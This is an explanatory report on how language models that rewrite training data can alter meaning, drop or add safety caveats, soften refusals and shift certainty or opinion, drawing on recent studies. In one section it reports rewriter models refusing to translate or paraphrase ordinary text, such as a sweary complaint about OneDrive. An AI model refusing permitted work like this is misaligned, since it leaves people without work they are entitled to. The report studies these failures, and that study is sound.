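# Risks of using a language model to clean training text

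## Training targets, safety labels and rewriting passes

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers first train it on an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web (pretraining), and then on a smaller set of example replies that turns it into an assistant. Many developers now have another language model clean the text before either stage. *DataOrchestra* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes using language models to clean and synthesize training data as common practice. This is risky because a model that rewrites a sentence can also change its meaning. If the sentence is a warning, a refusal or a cautious medical claim, a small change in wording can alter how the trained model later answers a dangerous or delicate question.

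The effect is easiest to follow in supervised fine-tuning, the stage that uses example replies. Each example is a pair: a prompt $x$, such as a user's question, and a training target $y$, the reply that the developers want the model to produce. Software cuts the target into tokens (words or pieces of words) $y_1, \dots, y_T$. For each token it computes the probability that the model assigned to it, given the prompt and the earlier tokens of the target. Training then pushes down a single number, the loss:

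$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights. The formula is from Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the documentation for a popular fine-tuning tool, but with the prompt written out. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the sum, and a token at 0.01 adds about 4.6. Lowering the sum makes the target's tokens more probable after that prompt. When the prompt and reply are separate fields, the tool counts only the reply's tokens by default. The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a textbook chapter on this stage, concludes that the completions are what the model learns from.

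The training loss doesn't distinguish between the words developers intended and anything else in the target. A "not" and a comma count equally, and so does a phrase added by a rewriter. *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Yang, Pang and colleagues, 2024) includes a maths solution that came back from the rewriter with "Here is the response:" at the top, and those words became part of the target. One such row has little effect, but if a rewriter makes the same change in thousands of rows, they all push the model in the same direction. According to the RLHF Book chapter, models can recover from some noise in their fine-tuning data if further training stages follow, but this doesn't establish whether they also recover from a consistent slant.

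### Rewriting passes and their purposes

A rewriting pass is an automated step in which a language model, the rewriter, produces a new version of each text in a dataset. For fine-tuning data it has the form

$$y' = R(x, y)$$

where $R$ is the rewriter together with its instructions, and $y'$ takes the place of $y$ as the target. The prompt usually stays as it was. Pretraining documents have no prompt, so there the rewriter works from the text alone. $R$ is also seldom a fixed function: most rewriters sample their output, and the same row can come back in different words on a second run.

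Developers run these passes to repair text, make its style uniform and remove stock phrases. Huang and colleagues use a rewriter on web text to fix broken tables and formulas, bad grammar and scrambled layout. *Reformatted Alignment* (2024) describes a pass in which a model such as ChatGPT rewrites existing answers in a preset format. Developers remove stock phrases because they carry little information and the model would learn to repeat them. These phrases include menus, cookie notices and sign-offs in web text, and openings like "As an AI language model" in assistant replies.

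Training a model on targets worded differently from its own output shifts it away from its usual wording. *Bridging Writing Manner Gap in Visual Instruction Tuning by Creating LLM-aligned Instructions* (Jing, Fei and Lu, 2025) gives the example of a picture caption in which the training answer has "showcases" where the model would have used "depicts". Enough shifts of this kind can make the model lose skills it already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. One remedy is to have the model rephrase the targets before it trains on them. Yang and colleagues do this in self-distillation fine-tuning, and in *Mind the Gap* (2025) the model restates an expert's solution in its own words whenever it cannot solve the problem itself.

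Rewriting training targets can reduce the general ability a model loses in fine-tuning. In *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a rewriter, rewarding it for varied rewrites to which the original model assigned high probability given only the question. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on maths solutions. Its average on general benchmarks fell from 45.2 to 37.3 with the original solutions as targets, but only to 43.2 with the rewritten ones. Its maths average rose from 18.9 to 21.1 with the rewrites and to 21.8 with the originals. Developers therefore have a good reason to rewrite even text with no visible defect, so a rewriting pass may change a large part of a dataset.

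### Cleaning and transformation

A cleaning pass should preserve the meaning of a text, while a transformation pass should change it. Huang and colleagues use both in one pipeline for pretraining data. Their repair step instructs the rewriter to make "a meaning-preserving rewrite, not a knowledge-adding one". Another step, for texts dense in knowledge or reasoning, has the same rewriter add examples, analogies and answers to likely questions, which makes the texts much longer. Transformation can also serve safety. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) have a model rewrite harmful web text to surround it with context and warnings.

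Nobody can judge a rewrite without knowing which kind of pass produced it, because an added warning is a success in a safety pass but a defect in a cleaning pass. The names that developers use for these passes don't help much. *A Survey on Efficient Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes "semantic rewriting" as preserving meaning through "controlled transformations", which counts as cleaning in this report. The survey treats toxicity control as a separate approach to better data, although rewriting for variety can also change a text's safety properties.

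Cleaning assumes that a text's form can change without changing its meaning. Developers know that this is false for some texts and don't rewrite them. *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025) excludes samples whose meaning or correctness depends on their original format, such as executable code and tables. Jing and colleagues exclude multiple-choice and one-word answers, and *Reformatted Alignment* excludes stories and poems. These exemptions are based on format or genre. A refusal or a dosage warning is ordinary prose, so it would normally be rewritten, even though its meaning can depend on its exact wording. Dropping "may" from "may cause drowsiness", for example, turns a possible side effect into a certain one.

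Some passes go further and mark certain cautions for removal. Huang and colleagues let a small model delete "disclaimer boilerplate" outright, along with copyright notices and site menus. That is surely right for most web pages, but a liability disclaimer can look like an overdose warning, and the model that reviews the deletions is instructed to let a deletion stand when it is unsure about a small loss.

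### Where the safety label sits

A safety label is a judgement about a text, such as safe, harmful, refusal or compliance. It can exist in two places, and a rewriting pass affects it differently in each.

A stored safety label is kept in a separate field from the text it describes. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini give web texts a safety score from 0 to 5, with a short justification. If a rewriter later changes one of these texts, the score stays the same and may no longer be accurate.

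A carried label is part of the text itself. Maini and colleagues also turned their most harmful texts (scores 4 and 5) into dialogues in which an assistant politely but firmly declines a request. The refusal serves as the label, so the dialogue needs no column marked "refusal", and the model learns to refuse by imitating it. If a rewriter softens the wording, it also changes the label. Because there is no separate label for the new text to contradict, the change can be detected only by comparing the text with a copy of the original.

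A safety label can also be part of the training text. Maini and colleagues insert a marker for potentially unsafe content into the text so that the model learns to associate the marker with such passages. The marker records a classifier's judgement, and a later rewriting pass could delete it if the prompt says to remove markup.

### The condition for a safe pass

Write $\ell(x, y)$ for the label that a careful human labeller would give to the reply $y$ after reading the prompt $x$. A cleaning pass is safe with respect to that label if, for every row,

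$$\ell(x, y') = \ell(x, y)$$

After a cleaning pass, a careful labeller should give the rewritten pair $(x, y')$ the same label she would have given the original pair. The test uses her judgement because the stored label may have been wrong from the start. The condition applies to each row separately, because a pass that softens a hundred refusals and hardens a hundred others damages two hundred rows, even if the dataset's average stays the same. The condition doesn't apply to a transformation, which is meant to change the text, so developers need a new label for $(x, y')$.

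In an invented example, the prompt is "What can I take for a headache?", the target is "Take 400 mg of ibuprofen with food. Do not take it if you use a blood thinner such as warfarin.", and the stored label is "safe". A rewriter told to make replies concise returns "Take 400 mg of ibuprofen with food." Every remaining word comes from the original, and a check for false statements would find none. But taking ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding, and the person asking has not said what else they take. A labeller who called the original safe because of its warning would have to withdraw the label, so the rewriting pass has failed on this row.

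Removing the warning does slightly more harm than failing to teach the model to give it. A target normally ends with a special token that marks the end of the reply, and in the rewritten version that token comes right after "food". Training on it makes the model more likely to stop there, where the warning used to begin.

The labeller has to see the prompt as well as the reply, because losing the warning matters much less if the user wrote that they take no other medicines, and much more if they mentioned warfarin. The condition also protects only what the labels are detailed enough to distinguish. If they record only whether a text helps somebody hurt other people, both versions of the ibuprofen answer pass, and the condition holds even though the warning is gone.

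A pass can go wrong in four ways, and one careless edit may do several of them at once:

- It changes the meaning, so that a claim, a number or an instruction is no longer the original one. Some of these changes leave the safety label intact (a wrong date in a history answer, say) and are still errors in a cleaning pass.
- It adds or drops qualifications. These are hedges, words such as "may" or "suggests" that lower the certainty of a claim, and caveats, the warnings, conditions and disclaimers that come with an answer.
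- It leaves a stored label out of date, because the text has changed and the label has not.
- It alters refusal strength, meaning how fully and how firmly a reply declines a request, on a scale from full compliance to flat refusal. "I can't help with that" may come back as "I'd be careful with that, but here is the general idea".

### Why the change is silent

Omissions are harder to notice than typos. The shortened ibuprofen answer is grammatical and helpful in tone, and what it says is true, so a reader would have to compare it with the original to see that anything is missing. In *Data Darwinism Part II* (2026), the instructions for designing cleaning prompts forbid placeholders such as "REMOVED" and require that deletions "leave no traces or indicators". This is sensible, since the trained model would otherwise learn to print the placeholders, but it also removes the only sign in the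 text that something was deleted.

The software doesn't raise an error either. Wang and colleagues check each rewrite for a correct final answer and sound reasoning, and go back to the original if it fails. Those checks suit maths problems, but a rewrite can lose a caveat and still pass both. During training, Hugging Face's trainer logs the loss, the share of tokens predicted correctly, the learning rate and a few similar quantities. None of them compares $y'$ with $y$, and in the usual set-up the trainer never receives $y$. The loss may even be lower after a rewriting pass, because the model can more easily predict text in its own wording.

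The remaining option is for people to check the text, but there is too much to read. The RLHF Book chapter puts a good fine-tuning set at around a million prompts, which would take more than 16,000 hours to check at one minute each. Jing and colleagues processed 361,000 rounds of conversation. Four human experts looked at 100 of the rewritten answers, but they judged only whose style the answers resembled. The same model that rewrote the answers also checked their meaning.

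If the errors are rare, a sample of that size would be of limited use even for checking whether the meaning was preserved. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) found that language models editing work documents over many steps made "sparse but severe" errors, which users without the time or expertise to review the changes could easily miss. Its error rates do not carry over directly to training data, but rare errors are hard to find by sampling there too. If a pass dropped an important caveat from one row in every 200, a random sample of 100 rows would contain no such row about 60 percent of the time, while a dataset of 361,000 rows would contain about 1,800 of them.

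## How far language models change text they are asked to preserve

Language models often change what a text means when people ask them only to edit it. Three studies from 2026 measured this in student essays, social media posts and work documents. None used training data, so their results need some adjustment before they apply to cleaning it.

### Student essays under five instructions

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) uses 86 essays that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT's release. Each student argued for or against self-driving cars as if for a local newspaper, received comments from an expert and wrote a second draft. The researchers gave the first drafts to three models (gpt-5-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and a version of Claude Haiku) and compared the models' versions with the students' second drafts.

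Each model worked under five instructions. Their names in the paper are only a loose guide to their wording:

| Name | Instruction to the model |
| --- | --- |
| General | Revise the essay |
| Minimal | Rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count |
| Grammar | Revise the essay for grammar |
| Completion | Finish the essay from its first paragraph |
| Expansion | Expand on the draft's ideas with more detail and depth |

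The "minimal" prompt was an instruction to rewrite the text, and it limited only the length, not the extent of the changes. None of the five prompts included an instruction to keep the meaning. The grammar prompt is the closest to a cleaning pass.

To measure the change, the researchers used a separate model to compute an embedding of each text, which is a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. A greater distance between the embeddings of a draft and its revision indicates a larger change. These distances have no natural unit, so they are meaningful only when compared with each other.

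Asking a model to rewrite an essay moved it about five to nine times as far as asking it to correct the grammar. When gpt-5-mini worked without the expert's comments, its edits moved the essays by 0.051 under the grammar instruction, 0.240 under "minimal" and 0.361 under expansion. For gemini-2.5-flash, the shift was 0.039 under grammar and 0.347 under "minimal".

The expert's comments also made a large difference. Measured with a second embedding model, grammar edits moved the essays by 0.010 to 0.013 when the editing model worked without the expert's comments. With the comments, the shift was about three times as large, at 0.033 for gemini-2.5-flash and 0.042 for gpt-5-mini. This weakens one of the paper's main claims, that models significantly alter meaning even when they are given expert feedback and asked only for grammar edits. The feedback covered claims, evidence and reasoning as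 well as word choice, so it conflicted with the instruction to revise for grammar, and some of the resulting change is what the expert wanted.

Abdulhai and colleagues also compared word frequencies before and after each edit. If $P(w)$ is the share of the draft's words that are the word $w$, and $Q(w)$ is its share in the revision, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_w P(w)\log\frac{P(w)}{M(w)}+\frac12\sum_w Q(w)\log\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}$$

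where $M$ is the average of $P$ and $Q$. It is zero when the two texts use the same words equally often, and it grows as they share less vocabulary. The students' own revisions mostly came out between 0.2 and 0.3. Under the "minimal" instruction, with the expert's comments, the three models averaged between 0.57 and 0.62. Claude Haiku averaged only 0.476 under the general instruction, so it replaced more of the students' vocabulary when the instruction was supposedly minimal.

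All three models also moved the essays in the same direction, into a region of the embedding space that held no human-written essay, whereas the students' revisions moved them in many different directions. Part of this shift was stylistic. Even after "minimal" edits, the essays had 40 to 87 percent more adjectives and 31 to 56 percent fewer pronouns. But the researchers also describe a drift in content towards support for self-driving cars. Under the general instruction, positive words rose by 37 to 54 percent and negative words by 24 to 38 percent, so the essays became more emotional as well as more favourable.

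### A grammar edit that reversed an argument

The paper's clearest example comes from the grammar instruction. A student had written that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku reversed the reason, changing it to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits".

The student's reason was that the "perks" of the cars "do not outweigh" the "cons". The model replaced "perks" with "benefits" and "cons" with "drawbacks", which are fair synonyms, but it also swapped their places. The edited reason is that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, which is an argument for the cars.

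The model reversed the student's reason but kept the statement that America is not ready, so the conclusion no longer follows. Two other changes soften the contradiction. The model dropped "perhaps", which had made the conclusion tentative, and it added that America is not ready "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages", which turns an objection to self-driving cars into a question of timing. In the sentence before, the student's "lingering tension" became tension that would last "until production costs are reduced", a claim the student had not made there. None of these changes corrected a grammatical mistake.

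The same swap would be dangerous in a training target. Suppose a reply about a drug contains "the benefits do not outweigh the risks for most patients" and a rewriter swaps "benefits" and "risks". The new sentence has the same words and is just as fluent, but it favors the drug.

Other grammar edits in the paper weaken a position without reversing it. One student concluded that self-driving cars "will be more of a hindrance to society than a help" and wanted the effort spent on ordinary cars and driver education instead. In gpt-5-mini's grammar edit, the cars are only "likely" to be a hindrance "in the near term". The model also added a recommendation to continue "cautious, well-regulated testing". Changing "will be" to "likely to be" is certainty distortion, a shift in how confidently a text states its claims.

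These are individual examples. Abdulhai and colleagues write that the models frequently changed the students' conclusions, but they base this on a qualitative reading of the essays and don't count how many of the 86 conclusions changed. In the paper's other experiment on opinions, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. The share of neutral essays was 69 percent higher among those who relied heavily on a chatbot than among those who had no chatbot. That result is less relevant to cleaning, because the chatbot wrote much of the text and the participants chose how much to use it.

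### Which way edits push an opinion

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, measured changes of opinion on a larger scale and with an instruction closer to a cleaning prompt. They told nine models from five families to keep "the user's voice and meaning" while working on short texts. In the main task, they asked the models to improve a Twitter post, make it more engaging or write a more polished version. The posts were about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump.

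The researchers scored every post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), using a set of classifiers that matched the human labels about 87 percent of the time. If the original post scored $x_i$ and the edited one $y_i$, the bias of that edit is

$$\beta_i = y_i - x_i$$

On a given topic, the edits moved posts in the same direction whichever side the author was on, whereas a model that preserved opinions would have an average bias near zero. Google's gemma-3-12b-it moved posts towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, where it moved them towards "against". The other models showed similar patterns, although a few combinations of model and topic showed no clear bias. In the main analysis, Tsirtsis and colleagues left out edits that switched a post to the opposite side of the issue, since a user would be unlikely to publish them. Including those edits gave similar results.

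The models' politics don't explain this very well, because the same model made posts more favourable to both Clinton and Trump. A simpler explanation is that editing for engagement makes a post more positive about whatever it discusses, which would also fit the extra positive words in the student essays. Neither explanation accounts for atheism, since the edits pushed posts against it even though the models gave favourable statements about it when the researchers asked. Across all models and topics, the opinions that models gave directly correlated only moderately with the bias of their edits ($r = 0.41$), so asking a model for its opinions is a poor way to predict how its edits will bias a dataset.

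Some of the measured bias could also come from the classifiers. They too rely on embeddings, and they might score an enthusiastic post as more strongly in favour than a less enthusiastic one that expresses the same opinion. Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge that the classifiers may be inaccurate and suggest adding human judges.

A bias shared across edits matters more for a dataset than for any single row. Suppose each edit shifts the text by a constant bias $b$ plus a random error of typical size $\sigma$. Averaged over $N$ independent edits, the random part shrinks to about $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, while the bias stays at $b$. With 100,000 rows, the random part is roughly 300 times smaller than in a single row. A bias too slight to notice in one row can then be the main difference between the rewritten dataset and the original.

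The paper also simulates social networks, in which the edits shifted average opinion by up to 8.9 times their one-off bias. That multiplier doesn't apply to training data, because it comes from simulated people repeatedly influencing one another, and a single rewriting pass has no such feedback.

### Work documents and clustered damage

DELEGATE-52, a benchmark from Laban and colleagues that doesn't depend on embeddings, covers 52 professional domains, including accounting, recipes, subtitles and crystallography. Its tasks come in pairs, and the second task in each pair should undo the first. In one pair, a model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, and then a fresh session of the same model merges the files back into date order. If both edits are perfect, the result is equivalent to the original document, so the researchers can score the model without writing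 a correct answer by hand.

Each domain has its own program, which breaks the document into its parts and compares them with the original's. Ingredients and steps each make up 40 percent of a recipe's score, and tips make up the other 20 percent. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score sharply, but writing 0.2 kg instead of 200 g makes no difference.

The researchers ran 19 models through ten of these round trips, or 20 edits. The table gives scores out of 100 for five of the models, and the share of runs with at least one severe error, meaning a round trip that lowered the document's score by 10 points or more.

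| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a severe error after 2 edits | Runs with a severe error after 20 edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 6.5% | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 13.7% | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 13.9% | 55.2% |
| GPT 5 Mini | 86.3 | 45.1 | 23.5% | 77.1% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 77.2% | 96.4% |

The three strongest models in the test lost an average of 25 percent of the content after 20 edits. The average loss across all 19 models was 50 percent.

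Many round trips left the document almost intact before a single one lowered its score by 10 to 30 points or more. These severe errors accounted for 81 to 97 percent of all the damage, depending on the model. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the frontier models mostly kept it but introduced errors. Such errors are harder to detect when checking a dataset, because a deletion makes the text shorter.

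Because the damage is uneven, a small sample can miss it. Two rewritten datasets could each lose 1 percent of their content in different ways. In one, every row loses 1 percent, and a careful reader who compares ten rows with their originals will probably notice a pattern. In the other, one row in 50 loses half its content and the rest lose nothing, so ten random rows will most likely show no damage.

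If a fraction $p$ of rows is badly damaged, a random sample of $n$ rows contains none of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a 95 percent chance of including at least one, the sample needs about $3/p$ rows, or 150 if 2 percent of rows are damaged. Whoever checks the sample must also recognise the damage, and a swap like "benefits" for "drawbacks" is easy to miss.

### Applying the results to training data

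The error rates in DELEGATE-52 are probably higher than the same model would produce in an ordinary cleaning pass. Its documents run to several thousand tokens, and the models were also given 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related but unnecessary material. The models had to reorganise whole files, which Laban and colleagues found harder than making local changes. Much of the loss built up over repeated edits, whereas a cleaning pass usually edits each reply once. With documents of about 1,000 tokens, GPT 5.4 scored 97.3 after two edits, which is still a noticeable loss for a short document but much smaller than 25 percent.

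Other differences suggest the damage could be greater. A developer with millions of rows to rewrite has good reason to use a cheap model, and GPT 5 Mini lost almost 14 percent after two edits. In Python code, 17 of the 19 models preserved everything, but models generally did worse on natural language, and refusals and medical warnings are written in natural language. Newer models are much better at preserving text. OpenAI's score after 20 edits rose from 14.7 with GPT 4o to 71.5 with GPT 5.4, released 16 months later. But a dataset keeps the errors of the model that rewrote it, even after better models are released.

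The essay results are harder to apply, because embedding distance depends on style as well as meaning. Using fewer pronouns and more formal wording would change an essay's embedding even if every claim stayed the same, and cleaning is often meant to change style. For example, gpt-5-mini's "minimal" edit rephrased most of one student's essay but still said that the writer was wary of self-driving cars and would not buy one.

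In their own second draft, that student went from being wary of self-driving cars to arguing that society should not popularise them at all, and added new arguments about lost jobs and inattentive passengers. This is arguably a bigger change of position than the model made, yet the students' revisions as a group had smaller embedding shifts than the model's. A small shift therefore doesn't mean that the position stayed the same. Laban and colleagues likewise found that general similarity measures explained at most a quarter of the variation in their own scores.

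The students' second drafts are also too loose a standard for a cleaning pass, because the students were free to change their minds and a cleaning pass must keep the original meaning. A rewriter could stay closer to the original than the students did and still be unfit for cleaning training text. The second drafts are a sensible baseline for a writing assistant, which should help people say what they would have said with more time.

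Of the three settings, the Twitter posts are closest to training targets. They are short, the model edited each one in a single pass, and the prompt told it to keep the meaning. A rewriter could therefore plausibly introduce a consistent lean into training data too, even with a prompt that forbids it. However, asking a model to make a post more engaging is more likely to produce stronger language than asking it to fix formatting, and most training replies don't take sides on abortion or atheism.

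These studies also do not show whether a model's edits would bias text about safety toward more caution or less. If edits make texts more positive, they might soften refusals and warnings. But gpt-5-mini's essay edits also added calls for caution, regulation and further testing that the students had not made, and similar edits to a training set would add caveats to replies that had none.

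## Added content, lost hedges and new caveats

A rewriter can make a text more cautious by adding a warning or less cautious by dropping a "may", and one edit can do both. The table below sorts the changes by what the rewriter adds or removes. Most of the examples come from two studies. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (Vasileva and Sim, 2026) catalogues the extra text that language models produce when they translate. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how rewriting changes the certainty of scientific and medical sentences.

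| Change | Before | After | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Added fact | "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" | North Korea's nuclear and ballistic missile program (in Dutch) | Vasileva and Sim |
| Wrapper text | "1/3" | "'1/3' (no translation needed, as it's a numerical fraction)" | Vasileva and Sim |
| Hedge removed | "The cardiac silhouette appears top normal in size." | "The heart is a normal size." | Belem and colleagues |
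| Hedge inserted | Longer exercise sessions: "is recommended" | Longer exercise sessions: "It is suggested" | Belem and colleagues |
| Safety caveat added | "Apply the grout within 20 minutes." | "Apply the grout within 20 minutes. Always consult a professional before attempting home repairs." | Invented |

The guess about North Korea may well be right, but the source sentence had only "its". The heart example loses the hedge "appears" and also the detail in "top normal", which means at the upper end of the normal range.

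### Facts absent from the source

In *RefineX*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct clean web pages for pretraining, with a prompt that allowed it only to delete material such as adverts and stray links. They sorted the pages into five groups by quality, sampled 100,000 from each, and counted the words in the cleaned versions that were not in the originals. The model added 5.5 new words per 1,000 tokens in the worst group and 19.3 in the second best, or roughly three to ten words on a page of 500 tokens.

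Many of these words are probably harmless. Bi and colleagues report that the model corrected spelling and changed sentence structure, and a corrected misspelling counts as a new word. The count also excludes false claims the model makes from words already on the page. It therefore measures how often the model broke a delete-only instruction, and the number of invented facts could be much lower.

A developer who relied on an automatic quality score would choose full rewrites over the deletion method that Bi and colleagues recommend, even though the rewrites add text. Among pages of middling quality, the full rewrites raised the scores of 59 percent, while the deletion method raised the scores of 41 percent. The deletion method trains a small model to output deletion commands, which a program then carries out, so it adds no words.

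Deletion commands can still remove a "not" or a warning, and they cannot repair a broken sentence. *UltraX* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore also allows insertions and replacements. This brings back the risk of added facts, but each addition is an explicit command that a person can inspect.

A language model can invent content when it edits text. The 2026 paper *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* lists some of the worst edits by models that were rewriting arguments to make them more appropriate. One model replaced "This is no different." with a claim that the government requires women to undergo screening for certain conditions before they run for office. The researchers selected this edit for its very low similarity to the original, so it doesn't show how common such inventions are.

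Small additions are harder to catch. Vasileva and Sim found that similarity scores could miss an extra word or phrase that fitted the context. Their detector flags runs of at least two or three words with no counterpart in the source, because flagging shorter runs gave too many false alarms. It would miss a single added word, even a "not" that reversed the meaning of a safety warning.

### Wrapper text and refusals

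Chat models often add a greeting or comment, such as "Sure! Here is", to the requested text. Some prompts for rewriting training data now forbid this. For example, the paraphrasing prompt in *KItCAT* (2026), a paper on a method for teaching models new facts, rules out "any preamble or explanation".

Dingfelder and Riess (2025), in *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper*, counted wrapper text in DetectRL, a dataset for training and testing detectors of machine-written text. They read a sample, wrote search patterns for the telltale phrases they noticed, and ran them over 56,000 entries from four models. The patterns matched 20,325 entries, or 36 percent.

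| Model | All matches | Openings such as "Here is" | Refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude-instant | 13,796 | 13,261 | 448 |
| Google-PaLM | 4,252 | 1,585 | 1,703 |
| Llama-2-70b | 1,990 | 1,352 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 287 | 8 | 6 |

Some matches are false positives because a few patterns include ordinary words such as "abstract". The models are also several generations old, and many of the tasks asked for new text, so one third is not a good estimate of how often a modern cleaning pass would produce wrapper text. Such phrases appeared in 98.5 percent of Claude-instant's entries but only a few hundred of ChatGPT's, so a prompt that produces clean output from one model may not do so from another.

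Wrapper text was difficult to remove. Dingfelder and Riess deleted everything from the start of a matched phrase to the next colon or the end of the sentence. Sometimes this removed too little. If an invented reply begins "Here is your review. I kept it casual, as you asked: The pasta was cold," the rule deletes the first sentence but leaves "I kept it casual, as you asked." In other entries it removed too much and left the text unusable, which can happen when the answer begins in the same sentence as the greeting.

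To find leftover contamination, Dingfelder and Riess trained a detector on the contaminated data and flagged cleaned entries that it still rated as most likely machine-written. To find excessive cuts, they looked for very short entries and for entries whose length differed greatly from that of the matching human text. They then gave the flagged entries to gpt-4.1-mini with an instruction to remove only the contamination. This repair was another rewriting pass, so it could introduce new errors. They did not check every entry by hand and expect that some contamination remains.

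Their experiments also show that a model can learn to depend on wrapper text. They put the phrase "Here is a 7 sentence abstract for the provided article title:" in front of 560 human-written texts. A detector trained on the original Claude-instant data classified 492 as machine-written, but one trained on the cleaned data misclassified only 16. These detectors only classify text, so the result doesn't show how strongly an assistant would pick up the phrase.

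Refusals are harder to filter out of assistant data than out of DetectRL. Every refusal in DetectRL meant that a model had failed to do its task, so Dingfelder and Riess could delete them all. A fine-tuning dataset also contains refusals that the developers want the model to learn. A search for "I apologize" finds both these and the cases where the rewriter declined to rewrite the text. A developer has to look at the original row to tell them apart.

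Vasileva and Sim give an example of a rewriter's refusal. Given a complaint, with swearing, about a file that would not open in OneDrive, the model apologised for not translating it and offered to help with a more polite version. If a rewriting pass stored such an apology as a training target, the dataset would contain an unintended false refusal. Briakou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs*, found that Phi-3-Medium and Aya23 sometimes returned an empty output when they did not translate.

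How often a model refuses depends heavily on the text. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), a model refused to paraphrase 31 of 53,966 benchmark questions, or about 0.06 percent. In *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B refused up to 8 percent of requests to translate user-generated content when instructed to preserve profanity. The higher figure is probably the better guide for a safety dataset, which contains a lot of the material that triggers refusals.

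### Measuring changes in certainty

Belem and colleagues provide the most careful measurement of lost and inserted hedges. Let $c(x)$ be the certainty that a text $x$ expresses, from 0 to 1. For an original $x_o$ and a model's version $x_M$, the change is

$$\delta(x_o, x_M) = c(x_M) - c(x_o)$$

Certainty distortion in a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ is the share of pairs in which the change is not zero:

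$$\mathrm{CD}(\mathcal{D}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x_o,x_M)\in\mathcal{D}} \mathbf{1}[\delta(x_o,x_M)\neq 0]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so a slight softening counts as much as turning a guess into a fact.

The researchers could not measure $c(x)$ directly from a text, so they used another model, gpt-5.4-mini, to compare the two versions. They labelled the versions only "Text A" and "Text B" and did not tell the model which was the original. The model reasoned about the wording of each, then chose one of five answers, from "Clearly A" through "No Clear Difference" to "Clearly B". The researchers ran every comparison twice with the order reversed, because such judges can favour a text for its position. If the two runs disagreed about the direction of the change, they counted the pair as a tie.

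To check the judge against people, 129 annotators rated 20 pairs each from a set of 240, after nine of the 138 recruits were excluded in quality checks. The judge's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the annotators' average, compared with 0.34 for a typical annotator against the average of the others, so the judge predicted the group's opinion better than one person did. But the annotators did not agree much with one another, scoring about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Careful readers often differ over whether a rewrite has changed how certain the text sounds.

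False alarms are the main worry with this judge. In an earlier test with a simpler prompt, it correctly identified 99 of 100 rewrites with lowered certainty and 91 of 100 with raised certainty, but it also reported a change in 13 of 100 pairs that were meant to be equally certain. A similar error rate in the main study could explain much of the lowest distortion rates, though not rates of 50 or 60 percent.

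Individual verdicts can look arbitrary too. Two radiology sentences contained the phrase "would be difficult to exclude". One rewrite changed it to "difficult to determine" and the other to "hard to rule out". The judge scored the first rewrite as clearly more certain than its original and the second as slightly less certain. These pairs come from a list of cases where the judge disagreed with an older classifier, so they are not typical.

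### Distortion rates by model and task

The scientific texts were 397 single-sentence findings, which the models paraphrased or rewrote for *The New York Times*. The medical texts were 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half chosen because they expressed uncertainty. The models paraphrased these or simplified them for readers without medical training. The table gives the percentage of outputs whose certainty changed.

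| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, simplified | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5.4-nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 37.5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 43.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 49.4 |

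Paraphrasing a scientific finding changed its certainty in 37.5 to 64 percent of cases. Rewriting findings as news changed it more often, partly because some models replaced cautious verbs with ones like "discovered", as science journalists often do. Genre doesn't fully explain the changes, since the same judge detected a change in 23.9 percent of news sentences that people had written about the same findings, well below the rate for any of the models. The researchers caution that this is not a controlled comparison.

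Larger models did not reliably do better. In news rewriting, Claude Opus 4.7 distorted 55.7 percent of findings, compared with 74.8 percent for Haiku, but gpt-5.4 did slightly worse than gpt-5.4-nano. When paraphrasing radiology sentences, Opus and Haiku had similar rates of 27.4 and 29.1 percent.

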